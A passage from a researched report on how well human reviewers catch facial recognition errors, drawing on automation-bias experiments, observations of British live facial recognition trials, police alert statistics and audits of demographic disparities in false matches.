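However, averaging three people's responses raised accuracy from 85% to 95% on genuine pairs, but only from 79% to 82% on pairs of strangers. The participants' drift towards answering "same" probably limited the gain on strangers, because accuracy on those pairs rose from 77% to 85% in the weekly version. A force that wants to prevent false matches should therefore check how pooling affects accuracy on strangers rather than rely on the overall score.

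In the study by Balsdon and colleagues, averaging the judgments of three unselected students raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.94, and averaging those of three selected students gave 0.96. Including more than eight people brought almost no further benefit. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, averaging the judgments of four examiners typically separated all 20 pairs perfectly. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm typically did too, and was more accurate than combining two examiners. In an earlier study, averaging all the forensic examiners' scores gave an AUC of 0.997, according to NIST.

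The researchers calculated these averages afterwards, from people who had worked alone. Colleagues who discuss a face before writing down their own ratings may not get the same benefit. Real teams can also do well, as the forensic laboratories did in the proficiency test, but Towler and colleagues do not know how those laboratories reached their answers.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Most experiments include a far higher proportion of impostors than real life does. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If officers with the error rates from the Sydney desk test checked 40,000 applicants, 100 of them impostors, they would catch 86 impostors and wrongly reject about 2,400 honest applicants, or 28 for every impostor caught. An office with that record would soon press its staff to accept more doubtful matches.

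Identity mismatches are also rare in everyday checks, as Mueller points out, and people are worse at noticing them when they are rare. White and colleagues mention laboratory work in which this effect appeared when mismatches made up 10% of trials. Only about 1 in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts was false, so its operators might miss a larger share of false alerts than a laboratory test would predict.

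Nobody goes to prison because of an answer in an experiment, so real reviewers may take more care than participants do, but they may also be rushed by a queue of other cases or an impatient detective. The Sydney officers took much longer than students to decide and gained very little accuracy, so extra care alone probably doesn't make up for a lack of ability.

The experiments also stop at the match decision, before anyone looks for corroboration, so a 14% error rate at comparing faces does not mean that 14% of arrests are wrongful or that 14% of passports go to impostors. The figures apply more directly to an operator who has only the pictures, and police pictures are often worse than those in the tests.

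White and colleagues propose inserting known matches into reviewers' ordinary candidate lists, an idea similar to the EDPS's planted errors. A police force could also tell reviewers afterwards which ones they got wrong, giving them the feedback that the Sydney passport officers rarely received.

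## Experiments in which people see the algorithm's answer

Unlike the participants in the previous experiments, an operator who reviews a face match usually knows that the software has already reported one. To find out whether people correct the software's errors, other researchers show them two faces and an answer, make some of the answers wrong, and count how often people accept the wrong ones.

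These experiments measure automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, by comparing people's decisions with and without the algorithm's answer. If people mistake two strangers for the same person more often when the screen shows "same" than when it shows no answer, they are relying on the answer as well as on the faces.

### Instructions to ignore the answer, or to check it

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated the screen used by officers who supervise passport gates. Students judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed two different people. Each pair carried a green "same" label, a red "different" label or a yellow "unresolved" label. The researchers made 60% of the labels right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

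The first 30 students were warned that some labels were wrong and told to ignore all of them, but the labels still had some influence. When the label was right, the students rejected 69% of the pairs showing different people and accepted 81% of the pairs showing the same person. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 61% and 72%.

Another 30 students were told to check each pair carefully, which is closer to what a police force asks of its reviewers. On pairs that showed different people, they were right 70% of the time when the label was correct, 69% when it was "unresolved" and 48% when it was wrong. A correct label therefore hardly helped them on these pairs, but a wrong one lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points, and they accepted slightly more than half of the false matches.

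In a third experiment, the researchers first built up trust by giving feedback at the start and showing no wrong labels until the last third of the task. Accuracy on pairs of strangers was then 39 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones. This is worrying because a real system may also be right for weeks before it makes a mistake. However, each student saw only one pair of strangers wrongly labelled "same" in that last part, and the figure for those pairs comes from 30 judgements.

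### A lower bar or a poorer eye

A wrong label might distract people from the faces, making them worse at judging whether two faces belong to the same person. Or it might leave that ability unchanged but lead them to require less resemblance before they say "same".

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates these effects. Let *H* be the share of genuine pairs that someone accepts and *F* the share of pairs of strangers that they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve:

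**Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)**

**Criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]**

Sensitivity is the ability to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and guessing gives a sensitivity of zero. The criterion is how much resemblance a person requires before saying "same", so people with a lower criterion say it more readily. Someone who starts accepting more pairs of both kinds may have lowered their criterion without losing sensitivity.

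Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, applied this method to the answers of 343 volunteers, who each rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. Some volunteers saw no labels, and the others saw labels that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Each pair was labeled "same" for about half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the rest.

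| Label | Genuine pairs accepted | Strangers accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the difference in criterion between the two labels is too large for that. Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels changed how people decided, and rejected an earlier explanation that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Labels attributed to a person and to a computer swayed volunteers almost equally, although more volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by other people than those made by a computer.

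A "same" label from the algorithm makes a reviewer's check less useful, even though people keep their ability to tell faces apart. The ratio that measures a reviewer's contribution in the odds formula was 3.7 without a label and 2.9 with a "same" label. The lower figure is the relevant one for live alerts, because every alert in effect labels the two faces "same".

The result may also not hold when the pictures are poor. Barragan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 people and put a digital mask over the lower part of one face in some pairs. The masks more than doubled the gap in criterion between the "same" and "different" labels, from 0.21 to 0.45. With masks, people accepted 33% of strangers under a "same" label and 13% under a "different" label, compared with 21% and 16% without masks.

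Sensitivity with masks was 0.67 under "same" labels and 1.19 under "different" ones. The margins of error overlap, but they are wide enough that some loss of ability remains possible. People were less accurate with masks than without them, but just as confident. An operator looking at a half-hidden face may therefore rely more on the software without noticing. A grainy frame from a shop camera could plausibly have the same effect, but the experiment tested only masks.

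### When the algorithm is better than the person

These experiments used fictitious labels, so they can't show whether a person and a good algorithm do better together than the algorithm alone. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, used a real algorithm's decisions on 80 pairs and added a few errors. Their 160 participants judged 40 pairs on their own and then 40 with the system's decision, knowing that it was right 95% of the time.

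Seeing the system's verdicts raised participants' average accuracy from 82.2% to 91.3%, but copying every verdict would have scored 95%. The system made two mistakes in each set of 40 pairs, and the averages imply that a typical participant corrected 1.1 of them but overturned about 2.6 of its correct answers.

Before they saw any verdicts, 130 participants said they trusted the system to help them and 30 said they did not. Those who trusted it improved more in overall accuracy. They also overruled only 53% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 67% for the others, although both groups got about 78% of such pairs right when they saw no verdict. A police force that judged its reviewers by their overall accuracy could easily miss that trusting the system made them worse at catching its mistakes.

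Thirty-seven participants beat the system, and 15 of them made no mistakes. Another 37 equalled its score. Working on their own at the start, these 74 people had got 85.7% correct, compared with 79.2% for the rest. Selecting reviewers by ability might therefore help, but the system made only two errors for them to correct, so some of the perfect scores were probably luck.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They decided whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

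After people saw the system's verdicts, their average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below the system's own. The verdicts helped most when people had only two seconds, because their first answers were worse. Final accuracy hardly depended on time, at 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten.

Seeing the system's verdicts made people less accurate on the pairs it got wrong. They gave up a correct answer in 33% of cases when they had been guessing, but in only 7% when they had felt certain. Judging by the published figures, people's final answers overruled only about a quarter of the wrong verdicts.

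On the face pairs the system got wrong, the share of correct answers dropped by about 45% at two and five seconds and by 31% at ten. That is much worse than in the trust experiment, probably because the faces were harder to compare and people could not look at them again. Hua and colleagues did not find that haste made people significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

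### When almost every pair is a match

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs showed two different people, a far higher share than at a real passport desk. This matters because, in an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that Mueller cites, people missed about 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when a tenth were.

Mueller's own experiments combined rare mismatches with a real algorithm. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people. The algorithm judged all 160 correctly, and participants knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar faces. They judged each pair alone and then again with the algorithm's output. For 54 participants this was a similarity score, and for the other 56 it was only the word "match" or "mismatch".

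Both groups improved by similar amounts, but nobody reached 100%, which they could have done by copying every answer from the algorithm. This shows that people sometimes overrule even an excellent system. Because the algorithm made no mistakes, the experiment couldn't measure how often people would correct one.

People who saw only the algorithm's verdict soon became more willing to say "match", even in the judgements they made before seeing the verdict. People who saw scores made the same shift more slowly. They also changed their minds less when a score was near the threshold, where the algorithm's answer was least certain. People who saw only the verdict gave every verdict equal weight and so became overconfident about these cases.

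The bare verdict may not have caused that group's bias. Another 111 people judged the same pairs without being told about any algorithm, and they were about as willing to say "match". The rarity of mismatches could explain both results, and the scores may have partly counteracted its effect. Operators who check live police alerts work in similar conditions.

Carragher and colleagues found a link between trust and how much people gained from the algorithm, but Mueller did not. Mueller asked about attitudes to AI in general, while Carragher and colleagues compared people's trust in the system they were using with their confidence in themselves. A general questionnaire about technology would probably be a poor way to choose reviewers.

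### How these systems compare with real ones

The table shows how often people did not accept the algorithm's wrong answer. In the experiments with a seven-point scale, "not sure" counts as not accepting a match.

| Experiment | Wrong answers that people overruled | Team compared with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, instructions to ignore labels | 61% of false "same", 72% of false "different" | Fictitious labels |
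| Fysh and Bindemann, instructions to check | 48% and 66% | Fictitious labels |
| Howard and colleagues | 75% and 66% | Fictitious labels |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 79% and 75% | Fictitious labels |
| Barragan and colleagues, masks | 67% and 52% | Fictitious labels |
| Carragher and colleagues | 53% if they trusted the system, 67% if not | 91.3% against 95% |
| Hua and colleagues | About a quarter | 78.9% against 92.3% |
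| Mueller | No wrong answers to overrule | Everyone below the algorithm's 100% |

The percentages vary so much because the experiments differ in the faces they use and the errors they include. When researchers assign labels at random, some of the pairs wrongly labelled "same" are strangers who look quite different, whereas the false matches an algorithm actually makes are look-alikes. Experiments with random labels therefore probably make human review look better than it is.

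More recent experiments use more realistic errors. In the trust experiment, half of the system's errors were the real algorithm's own, and the researchers created the rest by reversing the correct decisions it had come closest to getting wrong. Hua and colleagues created all six of their errors this way. A slightly worse algorithm would have failed on these pairs, so the reversed decisions are a reasonable imitation of real mistakes.

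Mueller found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's and algorithms' ratings of how similar two faces were when both images showed the same person. The correlation was weaker for pairs of strangers, but with only 16 such pairs, it could have been due to chance. If the correlation really is weaker for strangers, people may catch some of an algorithm's false matches because the faces don't look alike to them.

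The simulated systems also made far more mistakes than the best current systems make with good pictures. As algorithms improve, reviewers will see fewer errors and have less reason to expect them. But nearly all the participants were students or members of the public, and trained operators might do better. None of these experiments tested police staff on false alerts from their own system.

### Scores, criminal records and the top of the list

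A police search returns several candidates, often with extra information beside each face. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 American adults two such searches. Each paired a picture of a culprit from a real investigation with three similar-looking candidates, all presumably innocent.

In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the culprit, at 4.2 on average, and the one with the lowest score as least similar, at 3.2. But when they had to name the culprit, they chose each candidate about equally often.

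In the other search, the candidates came with random personal details. One had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the criminal record, 26% the man who had been in prison and 23% the man from the Coast Guard. About a quarter therefore chose a man with an alibi, which suggests that many had not read the details properly. When the researchers later asked participants what they had seen, 86% made at least two mistakes.

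Personal details may therefore be more dangerous than scores, but race could also explain the difference, because the faces in the search with scores were all white and those in the search with personal details were all Black. The correct answer in both searches was "none of them", yet 74% of participants accused somebody in the search with scores and 57% did in the search with personal details.

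The order in which fingerprint search software lists its results also affects examiners. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues studied this in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012). According to Stewart and Kukucka, the researchers shuffled the search results before examiners saw them, and the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

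In their technical report, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim describe giving thousands of lists to 23 professional examiners. The result means that a ranked list can influence an examiner even if it shows no scores. It also answers the objection that only amateurs defer to a machine.

### What might make the check more independent

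The simplest remedy is to remind reviewers that the system makes mistakes, as Barragan and colleagues recommend. They told 334 people judging masked faces that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The gap in criterion between the two labels was 0.16 for people told 65% and 0.25 for people told 95%, compared with 0.45 in their first experiment.

Their detailed figures are less encouraging. People still accepted 29% and 32% of strangers labelled "same" as matches, compared with 33% before. The gap between the two labels narrowed mostly because people accepted more strangers labelled "different". A police force would want the warning to reduce false matches, but it hardly did, even though it made people rely less on the algorithm.

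Reviewers could also judge the faces before they see the algorithm's answer. Experiments by Mueller and by Hua and colleagues used this procedure, and in both, people changed many of their answers afterwards. Its main benefit is a record of the reviewer's first judgement, so a supervisor can ask why an operator rejected a match and then accepted it on seeing the score. Mueller's results suggest that even the first judgement is not fully independent, because people learn from earlier verdicts what to expect. Neither experiment compared this procedure with showing the answer from the start, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

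The evidence on whether to hide scores conflicts. Mueller recommends always showing them because they helped people see which verdicts were uncertain. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding them, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Mueller's scores came from an algorithm that was always right, while Stewart and Kukucka's were random, so each experiment's design favoured the recommendation it produced. Mueller also describes earlier work by Carragher and Hancock, which found no benefit from adding a score to a plain verdict when people could answer only "same" or "different". Showing the score after a first decision seems a sensible compromise, because the reviewer can still learn that the match was borderline.

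The examiners in the fingerprint experiment favoured the top print even though the researchers had shuffled the candidate lists. Shuffling would help only if examiners knew about it and stopped treating the top place as a recommendation, which the researchers did not test. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023), Gibb and Riemen describe a police fingerprint service that already hides names and shows the stored print only after the examiner has analysed the mark from the crime scene. The service is considering removing scores and shuffling the list as well, but Gibb and Riemen say this needs more research.

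Showing the faces in random order and hiding their scores does not make look-alikes easier to tell apart. The Australian passport officers who did badly with candidate lists worked under both conditions.

Reviewers can also defer to a colleague. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), people learned a fictional super-recogniser's decision before making their own. Their accuracy and confidence both shifted towards that decision, and those with better face recognition skills were no less affected. An organisation that chooses talented reviewers therefore still has to keep them from seeing each other's answers before they decide.

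Pooling separate judgements has produced the best results so far, notably when Phillips and colleagues combined one forensic examiner with the best algorithm. The teams in which people saw the algorithm's answer did worse on average than the algorithm alone. These results are hard to compare directly because one study used experts and the others used the public, but there is good reason to expect a difference. A reviewer who has seen the algorithm's answer is more likely to repeat its mistakes, and averaging can't cancel mistakes they share.

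Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could combine the examiner's judgement with the algorithm's. This might suit a retrospective search, where the examiner has time to rate the faces before anyone reveals a score. But it would create a legal difficulty, because an examiner whose rating is only part of an average may not have the authority to change the outcome.

Pooling is harder with live alerts, because an operator who receives one already knows that the software has found a match. The operator could judge independently only if some of the pairs on the screen were known mismatches. Stewart and Kukucka similarly propose adding to candidate lists a few people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. If a reviewer picked one of them, the police would know at once that the identification was wrong and would not arrest anyone because of it.

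## Observation of live and mobile facial recognition in use

Researchers sat in police vans during Britain's first trials of live facial recognition and watched officers handle false alerts from their own system, a situation the earlier experiments had left out. The officers sometimes had only a few seconds to decide, with a crowd outside and a broken radio.

### South Wales and the word "assisted"

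South Wales Police began its trial at the Champions League football final in Cardiff in 2017. The Home Office helped pay for the system on condition that Cardiff University evaluated it. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) drew on observations, system records and operators' logbooks up to March 2018.

They proposed that the "A" in AFR (automated facial recognition) should stand for "assisted", because the software only suggested possible matches and an operator confirmed or rejected each one. They thought "automated" suited passport gates but not what they had seen the police do.

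The new word correctly describes who took the last step, but it does not show how much that person contributed. The evaluation's main measure could not show this either, because it counted an alert as a "true positive" whenever an operator judged it correct.

At the Champions League final, the system raised 2,632 alerts and operators accepted 78 of them, or 3%. Many watchlist photographs were poor, and the threshold of 0.55 was too low. Operators grew bored and frustrated. The force then switched to better photographs, a higher threshold and a newer algorithm. At three rugby internationals in early 2018, operators accepted 22 of 48 alerts, which the evaluation reported as a rise in true positives from 3% to 46%.

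By then the force had introduced new logbooks with a column for what happened after each alert. Of the 22 alerts that operators accepted, 5 led to an arrest and 7 turned out to be wrong when officers stopped the person. The outcome of the other 10 was unclear or missing. At least 7 of the 22 "true positives" were therefore false, and operators were wrong more often than right in the cases with a clear outcome. These records are themselves unreliable, since another table in the evaluation gives two arrests for the same matches.

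### London's 42 alerts

The Metropolitan Police held ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six from beginning to end and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. They recorded what officers decided about each alert and what an identity check then showed.

The system raised 46 alerts. Three came before the street officers were in place, and another was a repeat alert for somebody they had already stopped. That leaves 42. Adding up the alert-by-alert records gives the following:

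| Place (two days each) | Alerts | Staff rejected the match | Person disappeared in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers tried to stop 26 people and reached 22. They had the wrong person in 14 of those 22 stops (64%), close to the 7 out of 12 (58%) in South Wales.

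At Stratford, officers accepted every alert, all of which were wrong. Officers first rejected a match on the third day, when the watchlist photograph showed a much older woman than the person on camera. Some later rejections were also easy, such as two matches between people of different sexes. These rejections show that officers could catch obvious errors, but not how well they handled close look-alikes.

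Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts staff rejected. If all 16 rejections were correct, and we leave out the four people who disappeared, officers acted on every true alert and on 14 of the 30 false ones. That gives a ratio of 2.1 in the odds formula, which is the best case because any mistaken rejection would lower it. The Sydney passport officers achieved 6.7 on much easier pairs.

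A higher threshold might have achieved more than the reviewers did. In Soho and Romford, all nine wrong matches that led to a stop scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct ones scored above that. A threshold of 0.61 would therefore have prevented nine wrongful stops, but would also have missed two correct matches. However, it is easy to pick a good threshold after the event, and the numbers are small.

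The arrest figures are also misleading, because the number of arrests equalled the number of correct matches only by coincidence. Camera alerts led to eight arrests, and eight matches were correct, but only seven of the correct matches led to an arrest. The other correctly matched person had already been through the courts and was no longer wanted, but the watchlist was out of date. The remaining arrest followed an incorrect match, after a fingerprint check showed that the person was wanted for something else.

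### When either check is enough for a stop

The police had planned two checks of each alert. Staff in the control room, usually a van, would review it, and officers on the street would then compare the picture with the person in front of them. If both had to agree, the second check could reduce the number of wrongful stops but not increase it.

On the last day in Romford, street officers often decided for themselves to stop someone. Their phones received each alert at the same moment as the control room in the van, and they did not always wait for its decision. They made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times. Two of those people were on the watchlist and three were not. Fussey and Murray found that street officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone but frequently overruled a decision not to, so in effect either group could start a stop on its own.

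The phones also showed possible matches that had scored below the system's threshold, so the street officers saw weaker suggestions than their colleagues in the van did.

One of the people police wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. Control room staff decided that the match was not credible, but by then the officers had stopped him. Fussey and Murray describe him as visibly distressed.

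One of the street officers' two correct stops was of a person whom staff in the van had rejected. Similarly, in Soho, an officer hurried out after a match while a colleague was still studying the pictures and concluding that the ages were too different. The officer who went out was right, and it was the day's only confirmed match. But the day before, another officer had run after someone when the radio and tablets failed. The watchlist photograph showed moles that the person on camera did not have, and the two faces had different eye colours.

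Staff in the van sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding. This gave them time to think without losing sight of the person, but officers attempted a stop every time. When staff in the van disagreed, the practice became to intervene, which Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene".

Where the officers stood also affected the review. At Stratford they waited so close to the cameras that a flagged person reached them within seconds, which left the reviewers almost no time. Standing further away would have given the reviewers longer but made it easier to lose people, so a force that wants a real review has to accept that some wanted people will get away.

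### How police discretion and the software affect each other

Researchers from the two trials later wrote a joint article, *‘Assisted’ facial recognition and the reinvention of suspicion and discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2021). They argue that police discretion affects what the technology can do, and that the technology in turn affects how the police use their discretion.

The first half of this is fairly intuitive, since the police set the system up. In South Wales, an officer used to ordinary CCTV zoomed out to see more of the street. The extra faces overloaded the computer, and the software stopped detecting anyone.

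The police justified their deployments in Leicester Square by pointing to crime linked to the area's nightlife, but held them in the daytime because the cameras worked badly in low light. The limits of the equipment had therefore changed whom they were looking for. During quiet deployments, a rare alert made a tedious shift exciting, and Fussey and colleagues suspect that this made officers more willing to act on it.

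Alerts also change where suspicion comes from. Normally an officer notices something and then decides whether it justifies a stop. With live facial recognition, the software picks someone out first, and the officer decides whether to agree. Before some London deployments, officers heard in a briefing that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to disagree with it.

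Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the similarity score and look at the faces. Operators read high scores aloud anyway, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. When staff searching stored images found a possible match, they raised the threshold and ran the search again, and grew more confident if the same face came back. But the second search only showed that the face had a high score. It added no new evidence, because the same software had compared the same two pictures.

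Observations like these can't show on their own that the software caused a bad decision. A researcher can hear an officer read out a score and then see the officer accept the match, but the officer might have accepted it without the score. Only a comparison like those in the experiments can show whether the score changed the decision. For the same reason, we can't be sure that practice made London's officers more sceptical. They began rejecting alerts on the third day, but by then the place and the watchlist had changed as well.

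Observation is better than experiments at finding problems that nobody thought to test. No laboratory study of face matching would have predicted that street officers would overrule the operators in the van, or that a broken radio would cut short the review. Observation can also show that working with an algorithm doesn't force police to adopt a particular habit. Officers in London always settled disagreements in favour of a stop, but officers in South Wales did not.

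The researchers still preferred "assisted" to "automated" in 2021. Writing alone in *Facial recognition*, Fussey (2025) is more worried about what people might infer from the human role. He considers human review important but warns that its capabilities "are easily overstated" and that it can become a facade in place of real regulation.

### What the current figures measure

The software has improved greatly since the trials, when at least 14 of 42 alerts were false. In the year to September 2025, only 10 of 2,077 alerts were false. Its use led to 962 arrests that year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

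The force instead gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, based on more than three million faces scanned, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. As a share of alerts, the rate is about 0.5%, well over a thousand times higher. Both rates are correct, but the first is roughly the chance that the system will wrongly flag a person who walks past, while the second is the chance that an alert an officer receives is wrong.

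Even when a system wrongly flags few of the people it scans, a large share of its alerts can be wrong. Fussey describes a system that scans 100,000 people and wrongly flags 100 of them, which lets the police claim that it is 99% effective. If it also flags 25 people correctly, 80% of its alerts are wrong, although it has wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the crowd. An officer who has heard only the 0.1% figure is likely to trust the alerts too much.

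In London both rates are now low, so this objection is much weaker there. Later figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, and more than 2,100 arrests since the force began using the technology. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) covers six months in Croydon, where the force fixed cameras to lampposts. The system scanned almost half a million people and raised one false alert, and police made more than 170 arrests. However, Statewatch's *England* (2026) points out that the force had not released the full evaluation.

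The remaining errors may not be spread evenly across ethnic groups. Eight of the ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten alerts are too few to determine whether the system makes more errors for some groups than others.

### What happened to the wrong alerts

To judge the reviewers, we need to know how many wrong alerts they stopped. Few records show this, but some give the number of wrong alerts that officers acted on. The South Wales figures below come from police data published by Nation.Cymru, and the London figures for 2024–25 come from the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

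| Deployments | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts that officers acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, 2017 | 2,554 | 5 (0.2%) |
| South Wales, 2018 | 88 | 21 (24%) |
| South Wales, 2019 | 59 | 21 (36%) |
| London trials, 2018–19, without the four people who disappeared | 30 at most | 14 (47% or more) |
| London, 2024–25 | 10 | 6 (60%) |

The figures for the 2017 final are unreliable. They include 173 correct alerts, which would bring the total above the 2,632 that the system raised. BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* gives 2,297 wrong alerts. On either count, officers acted on almost none of the alerts.

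As wrong alerts became rarer, officers acted on a larger share of them. We would expect this if better software removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the look-alikes. Officers may also trust a system more when it is usually right. Another explanation for part of the change is that, at the 2017 final, the officers meant to make the stops were often dealing with something else, so operators couldn't always act on an alert even if they believed it. The last row is also based on only ten people.

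The number of people affected still fell. Police in London spoke to six people by mistake over a year in which the system raised more than 2,000 alerts, and Caerphilly Observer reports that South Wales Police had not acted on any incorrect alerts in the past five years. Better software probably explains most of the fall in London, since reviewers there stopped at most four of the ten wrong alerts.

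Officers may have stopped fewer people. A reviewer may have rejected those four matches, or officers may have failed to reach the people in time. Police usually record both as an alert without a stop. Even if the records separated the two, a mistaken rejection would look the same as a correct one, because nobody asks the person for identification after a reviewer rejects a match.

The government's figures for searches at the port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, use a better format, with separate columns for correct and incorrect alerts and for the interventions that followed each kind. However, two entries added in February 2026 show an intervention and an arrest but no alert. Even if every entry were correct, the police would still have to record why they did not act on an alert. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures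 suspicion* reports that Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens asked for something similar in 2021. They wanted forces to monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers depart from the system's advice.

When officers stop someone, they are supposed to correct any errors the reviewer missed, and they usually do so quickly. But after the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, in London, Computer Weekly reports that officers held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that an alert alone does not give the police reasonable suspicion, so a flagged person does not have to answer questions. Thompson's experience suggests that this right may be hard to use in practice.

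### Two confirmations in a supermarket

Shops also use live recognition. In 2024 the grocery company Foodstuffs North Island trialled it in 25 New Zealand supermarkets to detect people it had put on a watchlist for harmful behaviour in its shops. Two trained staff members had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it, a rule much like the one in the EU's AI Act.

The country's Privacy Commissioner examined the trial and reported in 2025 that it complied with privacy law. The cameras scanned faces about 226 million times, including repeat scans of the same people. These scans produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 (69%). The other 534 may include correct matches as well as false alerts that staff caught, since a shopper might have left before two people could look at the pictures.

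Double confirmation did not prevent every mistake. In Rotorua, staff confronted a woman they had mistaken for someone on the watchlist, and the company blamed human error. The rule required two people to confirm the match, so either both were wrong or the second check did not happen as intended. During the trial, the company raised the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5%.

### A match on an officer's phone

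An officer using facial recognition on a phone chooses whom to scan. The Romford trial included a few such searches. One officer photographed a person who had seemed to hide their face from the cameras, got a match for a serious offence and made an arrest. Another photographed a man with almost no explanation and found no match. Statewatch reports that the Metropolitan Police is now running a trial of handheld devices.

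American immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to compare photographs taken in the street with government records. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025. According to an internal Department of Homeland Security document that the site later published, people cannot refuse a scan and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years.

The most worrying claim comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. He told 404 Media that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials regard an apparent match as a "definitive" finding about a person's immigration status, and that an officer may follow it even if the person produces an American birth certificate. This is a political opponent's account of what officials told Congress, so it is weaker evidence than a written policy. If it is accurate, it undermines the usual argument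 for human oversight, because officers could trust the app over the documents that are supposed to expose its mistakes.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported court testimony that officers in Oregon had scanned a detained woman twice with a facial recognition app, which returned two different names, both wrong. The contradiction gave the officers a reason to doubt the app. If it had returned the same wrong name twice, they would have needed evidence from outside the app to correct the error.

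## Inspections and audits of the human check

Researchers have watched British officers handle live alerts, but hardly any outsiders see the roughly 25,000 database searches that British police run each month. Most public information about those searches comes from official tests, inspections and audits. A laboratory can measure how often the software is wrong, an auditor can check whether a force has a policy and trains its staff, and an inspector can find out what investigators think a match means. It is harder to find out how many wrong matches the staff catch.

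### A test of the software and a reply about people

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database's search tool for software errors but did not test the operators who review the results. At a threshold of 0.80, about 1 in 2,500 searches for white people who were not on file returned a false match, compared with about 1 in 10 for Black women. At lower thresholds, operators had many more wrong faces to reject.

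The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023 and published the results in December 2025. Its summary gives none of these rates by group. It says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups in its results. It adds that two people check every potential match, and that the police are confident that their training and procedures "protect the public from the identified bias". The police reissued their guidance to remind users of these safeguards, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm.

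This reply depends on operators being very accurate. Suppose they reject 90% of false matches, whoever the person is. Searches for people who are not on file would then produce a false lead about once in 100 searches for Black women and about once in 25,000 for white people. The operators would have prevented most of the errors, but Black women would still face about 250 times the risk. To bring that risk down to the level white people face before any review, operators would have to reject 99.6% of the false matches for Black women. The Sydney passport officers, who had an easier task, rejected 86% of impostors.

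A human check can reduce the number of people the police wrongly investigate, but it won't remove the disparity between groups unless reviewers are far better at rejecting false matches for the groups the software falsely matches most often. The Home Office offered no evidence that they are, and its summary has no figure for how many false matches operators reject in any group.

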